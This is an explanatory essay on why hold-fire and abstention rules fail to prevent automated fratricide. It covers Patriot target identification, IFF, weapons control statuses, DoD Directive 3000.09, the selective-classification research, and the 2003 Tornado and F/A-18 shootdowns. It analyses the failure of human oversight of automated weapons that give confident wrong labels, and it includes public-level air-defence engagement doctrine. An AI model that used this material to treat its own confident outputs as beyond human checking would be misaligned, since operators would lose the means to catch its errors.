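# Confident misclassification: why holding fire when uncertain does not prevent automated fratricide

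## How air defences identify a target, and what holding fire means

Fratricide, or friendly fire, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. In air defence, it usually means that a ground battery or warship shoots down an aircraft from its own side. The people who fire rarely see the aircraft. Software shows them a symbol and a label on a screen, and they act on the label.

Commanders commonly tell crews to hold fire when they are unsure what a target is. Engineers build versions of this rule into automated weapons, so that the weapon stops or calls for a person when its evidence is weak. The rule helps only if the crew or the system detects the uncertainty. In a confident misclassification, the system gives an object the wrong label and nothing in its output suggests that the label might be wrong, so the output gives no reason to hold fire.

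### From radar echo to missile launch

Patriot, a US Army air and missile defence system, is a good example because it automates much of the process and has a long public record. Each battery has a radar, missile launchers and an engagement control station where the operators sit. A battalion headquarters coordinates several of these stations, and an Air Force controlling authority grants permission to engage. Patriot defends against aeroplanes, drones, cruise missiles, tactical ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions and so threaten the battery.

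Suppose an allied jet is flying home towards such a battery. When the radar receives a series of echoes along a consistent path, the computer opens a track, which is its record of one moving object's position, speed and assigned label. The crew then works from the track, so if it contains an error about the jet, everyone who relies on it will be mistaken too.

The next step, classification, determines what kind of object it is. The software uses measurements such as speed, altitude and the shape of the flight path. A ballistic missile comes down steeply and very fast, while a jet returning to base usually flies level or descends gently. Identification then determines whose it is, using more varied evidence, including the answer to a coded radio query, whether the aircraft keeps to an agreed corridor, where it came from, what its own radar emits and what other units report. US forces then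 give the track one of a fixed set of identities, including friend, neutral, suspect, hostile and unknown. "Unknown" means that someone has evaluated the evidence and found it inconclusive, whereas a track that nobody has evaluated yet is "pending".

A mistake in classifying an object can also cause a mistake in identifying it as friend or foe. If the software classifies the jet as an incoming ballistic missile, there is little reason to ask whose it is, because friendly forces don't send ballistic missiles towards their own battery.

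In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) describes the steps leading to a shot as a cycle, drawing on more than 35 years' work as an engineering psychologist on Patriot and similar systems. The radar detects and classifies the object. People add outside information and context, judge whether the object is hostile and a valid target, and apply the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may fire and on whose authority. The decision whether to fire comes next, and an operator can still abort the missile after launch.

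### Identification friend or foe

The radio query is called identification friend or foe, or IFF. An interrogator working with the radar transmits a coded query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should send back a valid coded reply. In the basic, unencrypted modes of IFF, the reply is a number that the crew has set in advance. Civil air traffic controllers also use one of these modes, and call the number a squawk. These replies are useful for sorting traffic, but they are weak proof that an aircraft is friendly, because anyone with suitable radio equipment can imitate them.

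The encrypted modes, Mode 4 and its successor Mode 5, are for military use. Ground crews load a secret key into the interrogator and the transponder beforehand, and the key changes on a schedule. The interrogator sends an encrypted challenge, and only a transponder with the current key can work out the correct reply.

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the key or a captured transponder with the key still in it. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is an enemy, because friendly and civilian aircraft sometimes don't reply either. A friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed, or someone may have loaded yesterday's key. The pilot may have switched the transponder off over enemy territory and forgotten to switch it back on. The aircraft's body can block the antenna in a turn, the interrogator can have a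 fault, and airliners carry no military key.

IFF can only confirm friends, because none of the possible replies means "foe". A friendly jet returning with the wrong key produces the same IFF result as a hostile bomber, so a verdict of "hostile" has to come from other evidence or from a rule someone has set about how to treat silence.

### Patriot's two modes

Patriot's two operating modes differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person halts it. Specialists call the human "in the loop" in semi-automatic mode, making all or most of the decisions, and "on the loop" in automatic mode, watching the system work and stepping in when necessary.

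One of the main contractor's engineers told Hawley that the engagement logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, the American anti-ballistic-missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where friendly traffic is a minor concern and the tolerance for risk is very high. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered air, where there are far more chances to misclassify or misidentify a target. Early studies that Hawley took part in supported the view that automatic mode did not suit ordinary air threats because its algorithms were "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

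Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because engaging an Iraqi Scud was too complex and too brief for a person to take part in each step. The Army kept relying on the mode, which was still in use in 2003 when Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Hawley's main complaint about the design is that automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the engagement logic once it is on.

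An order to hold fire when unsure has opposite effects in the two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator who can't decide and does nothing has held fire, but in automatic mode the system fires if the operator does nothing. To hold fire in automatic mode, the operator has to find a reason to distrust the label and then act on it within the time the system allows.

### Hold, tight and free

US and NATO air defence doctrine uses three short standing orders, called weapons control statuses, because rules of engagement can run to many pages and a crew may have only seconds to act. Under *weapons hold*, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, it may fire at any target it has not identified as friendly.

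| Status | Track identified as hostile | Unidentified track | Track identified as friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | No shot without a formal order | No shot without a formal order | No shot |
| Tight | May fire | No shot | No shot |
| Free | May fire | May fire | No shot |

*What each status permits, leaving self-defence aside.*

Weapons tight and weapons free differ in the middle column, which covers unidentified tracks. Under weapons tight, a track must be identified as hostile before it can be shot at, so an unidentified one is safe. Under weapons free, an aircraft has to show that it is a friend, and a jet with a dead transponder may be unable to. Of the three statuses, weapons tight comes closest to the everyday idea of holding fire when unsure, but the protection it adds covers only unidentified aircraft. If the returning jet is labelled "hostile", it falls in the left-hand column,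 where both statuses permit the shot.

Commanders can also set different statuses for different kinds of target at once, such as weapons tight for aircraft and weapons free for ballistic missiles. This is sensible because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond, but it means the status that applies depends on how the target is classified. If the software mistakes a jet for a ballistic missile, the jet loses the protection of weapons tight before anyone has considered whose it is.

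Weapons control status does not remove the right of self-defence. Under US rules of engagement, a commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, so a battery under weapons hold may still fire at something that appears to be attacking it. Without this exception, a missile homing on the battery's radar might kill the crew while it waited for permission to fire. But the exception also puts friendly aircraft at risk, because the crew judges whether it is under attack largely from the track. If the system has labelled a friendly jet an anti-radiation missile and the jet is heading for the battery, weapons hold may not protect it.

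(Confusingly, "hold fire" is also the name of a separate emergency order in US usage. It means stop shooting now and, where technically possible, keep missiles already in flight from reaching their targets. Weapons hold is a standing condition that can last for days.)

### Directive 3000.09

Weapons control statuses bind units and their crews. The main US policy on the design of weapons that select targets by software is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the latest public version took effect on 25 January 2023.

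The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* sets out the categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does so while a person watches and can step in. Patriot fits the semi-autonomous description in one mode and comes close to the operator-supervised description in the other. Patriot is not unusual in this. Anduril, an American arms maker, markets its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission under supervision, yet in 2023 its chief executive described operators making the final decision on each engagement.

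The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) comes closest to setting a hold-fire rule for the weapon itself. Its policy section requires testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other operational constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

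Whether the passage covers misidentification depends on how broadly one reads "constraints". A broad reading includes it, since no commander intends to shoot down an ally. A narrower reading may not, since the passage names time and place but sets no threshold for how sure the system must be of a label. On either reading, the weapon can stop or request input only if it detects that the engagement has gone outside its limits. If the system has labelled the returning jet a missile, and the track is in range with time to spare, the engagement meets every condition the system can measure.

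Other provisions in the Department of Defense text address the problem indirectly. The weapon must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and its interface must give operators transparent feedback on system status. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks by engaging materiel targets. The second exemption fits automated air defence fairly well, but it lifts only the senior review, and the stop-or-ask passage still applies. Outsiders can't easily check how these rules work in practice because the department has disclosed little about which weapons have come under the directive, as DefenseScoop's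 *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes.

The directive's current text may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public one.

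A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether caused by the weapons themselves or by targeting recommendations from AI decision aids. The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own requirements into a draft defence bill that it finished on 10 June. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes them, weapons would have to allow human supervision and intervention, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, keep records of how they selected targets and give their controllers adequate monitoring data. The bill would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. These records would help investigators after a shootdown, but an operator who is able to stop the weapon beforehand still needs some reason to do so.

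That reason may become harder to find as the software changes. Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne combat system, follow fixed if-then rules, and engineers can trace a failure afterwards. Newer targeting software learns its rules from data. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that an algorithm trained for one theatre of war will give confident and wrong answers in another, with no signal that the operator or the system could catch at the time. The group wants Congress to pass a bill on the matter, and its general argument does not show that such errors are certain, but the older systems show that software can mislabel an aircraft without having learned from data. Under weapons tight, crews hold fire on a track marked "unknown", and under the directive's passage a weapon stops if it has registered a problem. Both rules may fail to prevent a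 shot when the system is wrong and reports no doubt.

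## What an abstention rule can and cannot catch

An order to hold fire when unsure is an example of what machine learning researchers call an abstention rule, or reject option. Such a rule withholds a decision, or passes it to a person, when the system's confidence score is too low. The study of classifiers that can abstain is called selective prediction. Most of its experiments use photographs, but its basic results also hold for radar tracks because they depend on how the rule uses confidence scores, not on what the classifier is sorting.

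### A classifier, a score and a threshold

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines an abstention rule using a classifier, a scoring function and a threshold. The classifier $h$ takes a set of measurements $x$ and returns a label, and the scoring function $g$ gives that label a confidence score. The designer picks the threshold $\tau$. The system gives its label if $g(x) \geq \tau$ and abstains otherwise.

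In air defence, $x$ might be a track's speed, altitude and flight path, and $h(x)$ might be "anti-radiation missile". A neural network's final layer produces one number per possible label, and the usual score is the largest of these. The numbers are positive and add up to one, so people often read them as probabilities. But the definition doesn't require the score to be a probability, or even to be related to whether the label is right.

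Older systems with fixed if-then rules fit the definition a little awkwardly. If the rules return only a label, the score in effect has two values, low for "unknown" and high for everything else. With only two values, a commander can't require stronger evidence before a riskier shot.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. A track is ambiguous if its measurements fit two labels about equally well, and novel if it falls where there was little or no training data (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025). An abstention rule catches either one only if it lowers the confidence score. If an aircraft unlike anything in the training data still gets 0.99, the rule treats it like any other confident case.

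### Where Chow put the threshold

C. K. Chow, who had worked on automatic character recognition in the 1950s, showed in 1970 how to derive the best threshold from costs. Suppose that a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs $C_e$ and abstaining costs $C_r$. Let $p$ be the probability that the likeliest label is right. Answering then has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_e$, while abstaining costs $C_r$ whatever the object turns out to be. Abstaining is cheaper when

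$$(1-p)\,C_e > C_r, \quad \text{which means} \quad p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

The threshold is therefore $1 - C_r/C_e$. If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this case to point out that the rule doesn't need an exact probability. The decision is the same whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

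Invented figures can illustrate this for a battery. If shooting down a friend is 100 times as bad as pausing to ask, the threshold is 0.99. If a missile may be seconds away and pausing is half as bad as an error, the threshold drops to 0.5. With only two possible labels, the rule then never abstains, because the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.5. So even a rational operator should accept weaker evidence as waiting becomes more dangerous.

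*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes a version in which different errors can have different losses. The system picks the label with the lowest expected loss, but abstains if that loss is higher than the loss for abstaining. Suppose the system puts the probability of a missile at 97% and of a friendly jet at 3%, either mistake has a loss of 100, and abstaining has a loss of 1. The label "missile" has an expected loss of 3, so the system should abstain. At 99.5% the expected loss is 0.5, so it should answer. This version still assigns one fixed loss to abstaining, which is unrealistic for a battery because waiting does almost no harm if the track is a jet but could kill the crew if it is a missile.

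A more serious difficulty is that real systems only have estimates of $p$. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) point out in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's proof assumes exact probabilities. In their example, two classes overlap, the estimates are wrong in the overlap, and no single threshold rejects the right cases. They propose a separate threshold for each label, which for a battery might mean requiring a higher score for "anti-radiation missile" than for "aeroplane".

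Fumera and colleagues tested this by classifying crops, such as potatoes and carrots, in optical and radar images of English farmland. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at rejection rates up to 20%. The team chose the thresholds on the same data they used for the comparison, which favours separate thresholds because they are more flexible, so the real advantage may be smaller. *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules* (2007) also found Chow's rule inappropriate when the probability estimates were unreliable.

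Setting a separate threshold for each class probably doesn't help much with confident errors. In Fumera and colleagues' example, the estimates go wrong where the classes overlap, so the doubtful cases have middling scores and moving a threshold can catch them. If the system gives a friendly jet a 0.999 probability of being a missile, the threshold for "missile" would have to be above 0.999 to catch the error, and many real missiles would fail it too.

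### Coverage and the errors that remain

Two numbers describe how an abstention rule performs. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers. Selective risk is the average cost of the answers it does give, which is simply their error rate if all errors count equally:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases answered}}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{error rate among answers} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{cases answered}}.$$

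Raising the threshold lowers coverage and is meant to lower the error rate too. Plotting the error rate against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) traces to Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener's work in 2010. If the error rate falls steeply as the system starts to abstain, the rule is removing mostly errors. A flat curve means the rule is discarding the same share of right answers as wrong ones.

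A designer can cap the error rate and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize the error rate. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same strategy as Chow's cost-based model, which is to rank cases by expected cost and reject those beyond a cut-off. An army buying a weapon therefore can't make up for a bad ranking by writing the requirement differently.

Abstention can work very well in the right conditions. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tested it on a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes and misclassified about 6.5% of them. They used roughly 5,000 photographs to choose the threshold for abstaining and another 5,000 to check it. When they set a target error rate of at most 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the second set and got 0.92% of those answers wrong.

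Their method also comes with a mathematical guarantee that the chance of the true error rate exceeding the computed bound is below a level the user sets, which was one in a thousand in this experiment. But the proof assumes that the cases in use come from the same distribution as those used to choose the threshold. The guarantee does not apply under distribution shift, when the data a system receives in use differ from the data it was built or tested on.

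### Calibration and ranking

A system's confidence scores can be "accurate" in two senses. Good calibration means that the scores match the actual share of correct labels, so 90% of labels with a score of 0.9 are right. Good ranking means that wrong labels have lower scores than right ones.

A classifier's calibration does not determine whether an abstention threshold can catch its errors. For example, a classifier that is right about 95% of tracks and gives every track a score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold either accepts all of its labels, including the wrong ones, or rejects them all. A classifier that gives 0.99 to every correct label and 0.98 to every wrong one is badly calibrated, since labels with a score of 0.98 are never right, yet a threshold of 0.985 stops every error.

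An abstention rule rejects cases that score below a threshold, so it needs a classifier that ranks correct identifications above wrong ones. Calibration helps with choosing the threshold. A commander who derives a threshold of 0.99 from Chow's formula needs a score of 0.99 to mean a 99% chance of being correct, but an engineer who sets the threshold by counting errors in trials doesn't need calibrated scores. Neither method can catch the errors that receive the highest scores.

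Heng and Soh (2025) show in *Know When to Abstain* that the best score for deciding when to abstain compares how likely an input is among the cases the classifier gets right with how likely it is among those it gets wrong. Any score that ranks the cases in the same order is equally good. They also prove that a network's largest output is an ideal score if it equals the true chance of being right for each input. Ordinary calibration is weaker because it averages over all inputs with the same score, so the classifier that always outputs 0.95 can be calibrated.

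Temperature scaling is the most widely used way to improve calibration after training. Engineers divide the network's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into scores. A temperature above one makes the scores less extreme. Scaling never changes the chosen label. With only two labels, it also keeps the cases in the same order by score, but with three or more, some cases can swap places. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which two inputs score 0.576 and 0.512 before scaling, and 0.411 and 0.428 at a temperature of three. They expect such swaps to be rare.

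To test whether temperature scaling helps abstention, Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks of different sizes on photographs in 100 classes. They measured calibration error, the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy. They also measured what they call the selective classification gap, which is how far a network falls short of rejecting every wrong answer before any right one. The figures below are from Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), and lower is better for both measures.

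| Network | Calibration error before and after scaling | Gap before and after scaling | Gap with an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.142, 0.008 | 0.086, 0.085 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.052, 0.045 | 0.033, 0.033 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.066, 0.050 | 0.031, 0.032 | 0.026 |

Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's calibration error but barely changed the gap. The ensembles did better, reducing the gap by between 16% and 24%, though most of it remained. Each ensemble averages the outputs of five separately trained networks, so a case on which they disagree tends to get a lower score and rank lower.

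These experiments count every error equally, but in air defence mistaking a friend for a missile is much worse than mistaking one type of enemy aircraft for another. The sizes of the gaps therefore won't carry over to a weapon. The reason calibration did so little should still apply, because rescaling scores without reordering them leaves the same cases with the lowest scores. So if a maker shows that a weapon's confidence scores are well calibrated, that is weak evidence that its abstention rule will stop errors.

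### A worked example with 1,000 tracks

Suppose, with numbers that are illustrative and not from any real system, that a system labels 1,000 tracks in a trial and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. The abstention rule refers the 100 tracks with the lowest confidence scores to a person, and these include 45 of the 50 errors. The system's remaining 900 answers contain 5 errors, a rate of about 0.6%. Removing 90% of the errors with 100 referrals is a good result for the trial.

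The system then goes to a new theatre, where it mislabels 200 tracks in 1,000. Suppose its confidence scores are no longer related to whether a label is right. The 100 tracks with the lowest scores would then contain about 20 errors, the same share as the rest of the tracks. If wrong labels tend to score higher than correct ones, those 100 tracks might contain only 10 errors.

| Situation | Errors in 1,000 tracks | Errors among the 100 referred | Errors in the other 900 | Error rate among answers |
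|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.6% |
| After the shift, uninformative scores | 200 | 20 | 180 | 20% |
| After the shift, misleading scores | 200 | 10 | 190 | 21.1% |

If the scores are uninformative, the crew handles 100 referrals and the error rate is the same as without the rule. If the scores are misleading, the rule makes the error rate slightly worse because it removes mostly correct answers. In general, abstaining lowers the error rate only if the rejected cases contain a higher share of errors than the whole set.

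Better ranking alone would not catch every error in the new theatre. Even if all 100 referred tracks were errors, another 100 would remain among the 900 tracks the system classified, an error rate of 11%. The crew would have to handle at least 200 referrals to catch every error.

A real weapon would probably use a fixed score threshold rather than a fixed number of referrals. If scores dropped in the new theatre, referrals would pile up and the crew would notice that something was wrong. If scores stayed high, there might be only 40 referrals. If 8 of those were errors, the error rate among the 960 answers would still be 20% (192 errors), yet the system would seem to the crew to need less help than it did in the trial. The crew can count referrals as they arrive, but usually can't count wrong labels until much later, if at all.

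Recalibration only partly solves the problem. Suppose engineers discovered the 20% error rate and scaled all the scores down to match it. The same 100 tracks would still be the least confident, so referring those 100 to the crew would catch no more errors than before. If the system instead referred every track scoring below a fixed threshold of 0.99, it would now refer almost all of them. That would stop the confident errors but leave the crew to identify the tracks without much help. To make the correction, the engineers would also need to know the true identity of many tracks from the new theatre.

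### The argument in five premises

The case against relying on a hold-fire rule to prevent automated fratricide has five premises. Some follow from definitions, and others need evidence.

1. An abstention rule acts only on reported doubt. This is a matter of logic, since by definition the system gives its label whenever the score reaches the threshold, whether or not the label is right. A crew member may have separate doubts and stop the shot, but then the safeguard is that person's judgement and not the rule.

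2. Errors can come without reported doubt. It is a matter of logic that they are possible, because nothing in the definition ties a high score to a correct label. Whether fielded weapons make such errors is a question of evidence. A single well-documented shootdown would show that they do, though not how often.

3. Combat makes such errors commoner than tests suggest. This is entirely a matter of evidence, and it requires more than a rise in the error rate. If errors quadrupled in combat but all had low scores, the crew would face a flood of referrals and the rule would still be working. The ranking has to get worse too, or at least fail to keep up with the extra errors.

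4. The human check tends to adopt the machine's certainty. This is a claim about people and also needs evidence. It matters a great deal to the outcome: of the 180 errors left in the example, an operator who overrules half would let 90 through, and one who overrules one in twenty would let 171 through.

5. The cost of waiting pushes crews to fire. Logic supports part of this, because Chow's threshold falls as abstaining becomes more expensive. How much waiting really costs a battery, and whether crews respond to that cost as the formula says they should, are matters of evidence. Unlike the other premises, this one also affects cases in which the system does report doubt, since a crew under enough pressure may fire anyway.

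Logic alone shows only that a hold-fire rule can't guarantee that a weapon won't attack its own side. That is a fairly weak conclusion, since few people would claim otherwise and no other safeguard offers a guarantee either. The stronger conclusion, that the rule leaves a serious danger in place, depends on how often wrong labels have high confidence scores in combat and how often operators overrule them. A defender of the rule could counter it with realistic trials in which wrong labels on unfamiliar aircraft mostly had low scores, or in which operators regularly rejected labels that were confident and wrong.

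## The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq may each show that fielded weapons can make confident errors. On 22 March, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator. On 2 April, a Patriot battery in central Iraq destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Both times, the crews' screens showed an incoming missile.

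The public evidence is much better for the Tornado. Britain published a fairly detailed summary of its inquiry, while US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, released only short findings. The US Army's board reports remain secret.

### The Tornado's descent

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair of aircraft flying home to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. After returning to Kuwaiti airspace, the crew ran through their checks, including the IFF switches, and the pilot began to descend.

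The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The track did not reply to an IFF query. The crew had about a minute to decide. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to defend themselves against one, so they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, just after the aircraft had begun its descent.

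The software classified the track by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics with programmed criteria. These were very broad because they had to cover the many kinds of anti-radiation missile on sale around the world. A Tornado descending towards its base met these criteria. The RAF board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria make sense for a system that might be deployed anywhere, since they rarely miss a real missile, but they also misclassify more aircraft as missiles.

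One of the criteria was the lack of an IFF reply, so the Tornado's failure to reply both contributed to the missile label and removed the main evidence that could have contradicted it. The board concluded that a valid encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the label and the shot.

Why the Tornado didn't reply is less certain. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 equipment before engine start and found it working. An RAF Regiment missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF query during the mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off, by accident or on purpose. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, and investigators found that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for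 returning with a failed IFF system, but a crew could follow it only if they knew it had failed.

The findings also corrected an early rumour. Soldiers at another Patriot battery initially heard that the dead aircrew were to blame, according to *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for the Dallas television station CBS 11 (Riggs, 2004). Press reports had said that the crew had failed to turn on their IFF.

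The battery's IFF interrogator worked in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The RAF board counted this as a contributory factor because it made the accident more likely. The missing codes may have made little difference that night, since the Tornado might not have answered in Mode 1 either if the power supply had failed.

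The battery probably lacked the codes because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone, not that a computer was making the decisions. It thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF system.

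*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the accident, traces how these faults combined. Without a data link, the battery had no Mode 1 codes and couldn't receive identifications from other units, such as radar aircraft. That left Mode 4 as its only source of identification, and Mode 4 failed. The battery had no backup way to identify aircraft, which the thesis lists as a safety requirement.

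American and British investigators agreed that the crew had followed the rules. Central Command's inquiry found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board also listed the rules of engagement as a contributory factor, because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft once the system had labelled it an anti-radiation missile.

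The board found that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting might well have saved two lives. But an order to wait when unsure gave this crew no reason to wait, because their display showed a missile, the IFF query had received no reply, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

### Launchers on standby

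After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any engagement. According to Hawley, they had fire units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The computer still detected, classified and selected targets, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

Putting the launchers on standby was a hold-fire measure. In one respect it was stricter than an abstention rule, because it blocked every shot, however confident the system was.

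Hawley has given two dates for the practice. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he wrote that it became standard in some units after the "fratricides", plural, but his 2017 account places it between the two shootdowns. Other evidence supports the 2017 account. Central Command and Riggs both describe an order on 2 April that changed the launchers' status before they fired, which makes sense only if the launchers were not already ready to fire.

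Just after midnight that day, Lieutenant Nathan White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a bombing mission. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the battalion's command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front made the same mistake, and its crew concluded that they and the troops they were defending were the target. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

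Riggs, a reporter who had travelled with the battalion, left Echo Battery before it fired and so relied on unnamed sources for what the crews saw. These sources described a track that several batteries were following, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on Echo's position. The command centre's display also showed another target, labelled "unknown", and friendly aircraft were clearly visible in the area.

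Seconds before the predicted impact, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley thinks the director meant only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The director had either never known this would happen or forgotten it under pressure. White radioed that he could see two missiles launch and tried to evade them. Navy officials told his father that the missiles reached his jet in less than ten seconds.

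The measure failed partly because, in automatic mode, readying a launcher also gave it permission to fire. In semi-automatic mode, a ready launcher would still have waited for an operator's permission. The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes as having the same effect as standby without the drawback, because operators must explicitly consent to each engagement.

A better switch would have given the director more time, but it might not have changed the decision. A battery meant to stop real missiles can't stay on standby forever, so somebody has to decide when to lift the hold. On 2 April the person deciding had the same wrong track as everyone else, and reports from two batteries supported it. If the people who can lift a hold depend on the system's label, then even a hold that covers every target works much like an abstention rule.

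### Central Command's account and Hawley's

Central Command's findings and Hawley's account give the same order of events but differ on what the crews were shooting at and what the command centre intended. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the parts of Central Command's summary about the launch order.

| | Central Command | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Operators mistook White's jet for a missile | Interference produced a false missile track, and the interceptor then found the jet |
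| The order | The centre "had to quickly launch" an interceptor and ordered the battery to launch status | The director wanted to get ready, not to fire |
| Conduct | Staff violated procedures for obtaining launch status | Crews did what the Army had trained them to do |
| Discipline | No disciplinary action | An Army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thought unwarranted |

The accounts of discipline may not conflict, since senior officers could have received the board's recommendation and decided against it. The board believed there was enough evidence after launch to terminate the engagement, and it faulted the director for not doing so. Hawley regards that criticism as hindsight bias, which is an understandable view given the few seconds involved.

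The director's intent is less clear. The Washington Post took Central Command to mean that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The words NBC News quotes are more ambiguous, because an order to "launch status" could be an order to prepare. Hawley studied the inquiry documents and interviewed people at the Army's air defence centre in 2004, but his fullest account came 13 years later and he calls it a mostly personal story. If he is right, the hold failed because the director misunderstood the controls. If the battalion command centre's staff knowingly ordered a shot, the hold failed because they felt sure enough to lift it. In either case, the shootdown would not have happened without the wrong track.

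The two sides also disagree about whether the system ever classified White's jet as a missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that there was no ballistic missile and that the interceptor, which has its own seeker for the last part of its flight, searched for one and found the F/A-18 instead. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, said that the system misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile, which is closer to Central Command's version.

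The versions may be compatible. The physicist Theodore Postol suggested to MIT Technology Review that Patriot batteries close to each other had picked up one another's radar signals. Their computers could then have generated false targets and matched them with real aircraft nearby. An official history by the Army command in charge of Patriot also named electronic interference as a possible contributor to the F/A-18 shootdown, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. It may be impossible to confirm this because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

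Interference would make the agreement between the two batteries much less reassuring than it seemed. Suppose, for illustration, that a battery mistakes a jet for a missile once in 1,000 encounters. If batteries make this mistake independently, two of them will make it together once in a million encounters, so a second report is valuable. If half of the mistakes come from something that affects both batteries, such as interference between their radars, they will be wrong together about once in 2,000 encounters, roughly 500 times as often, but the crews' screens would look the same.

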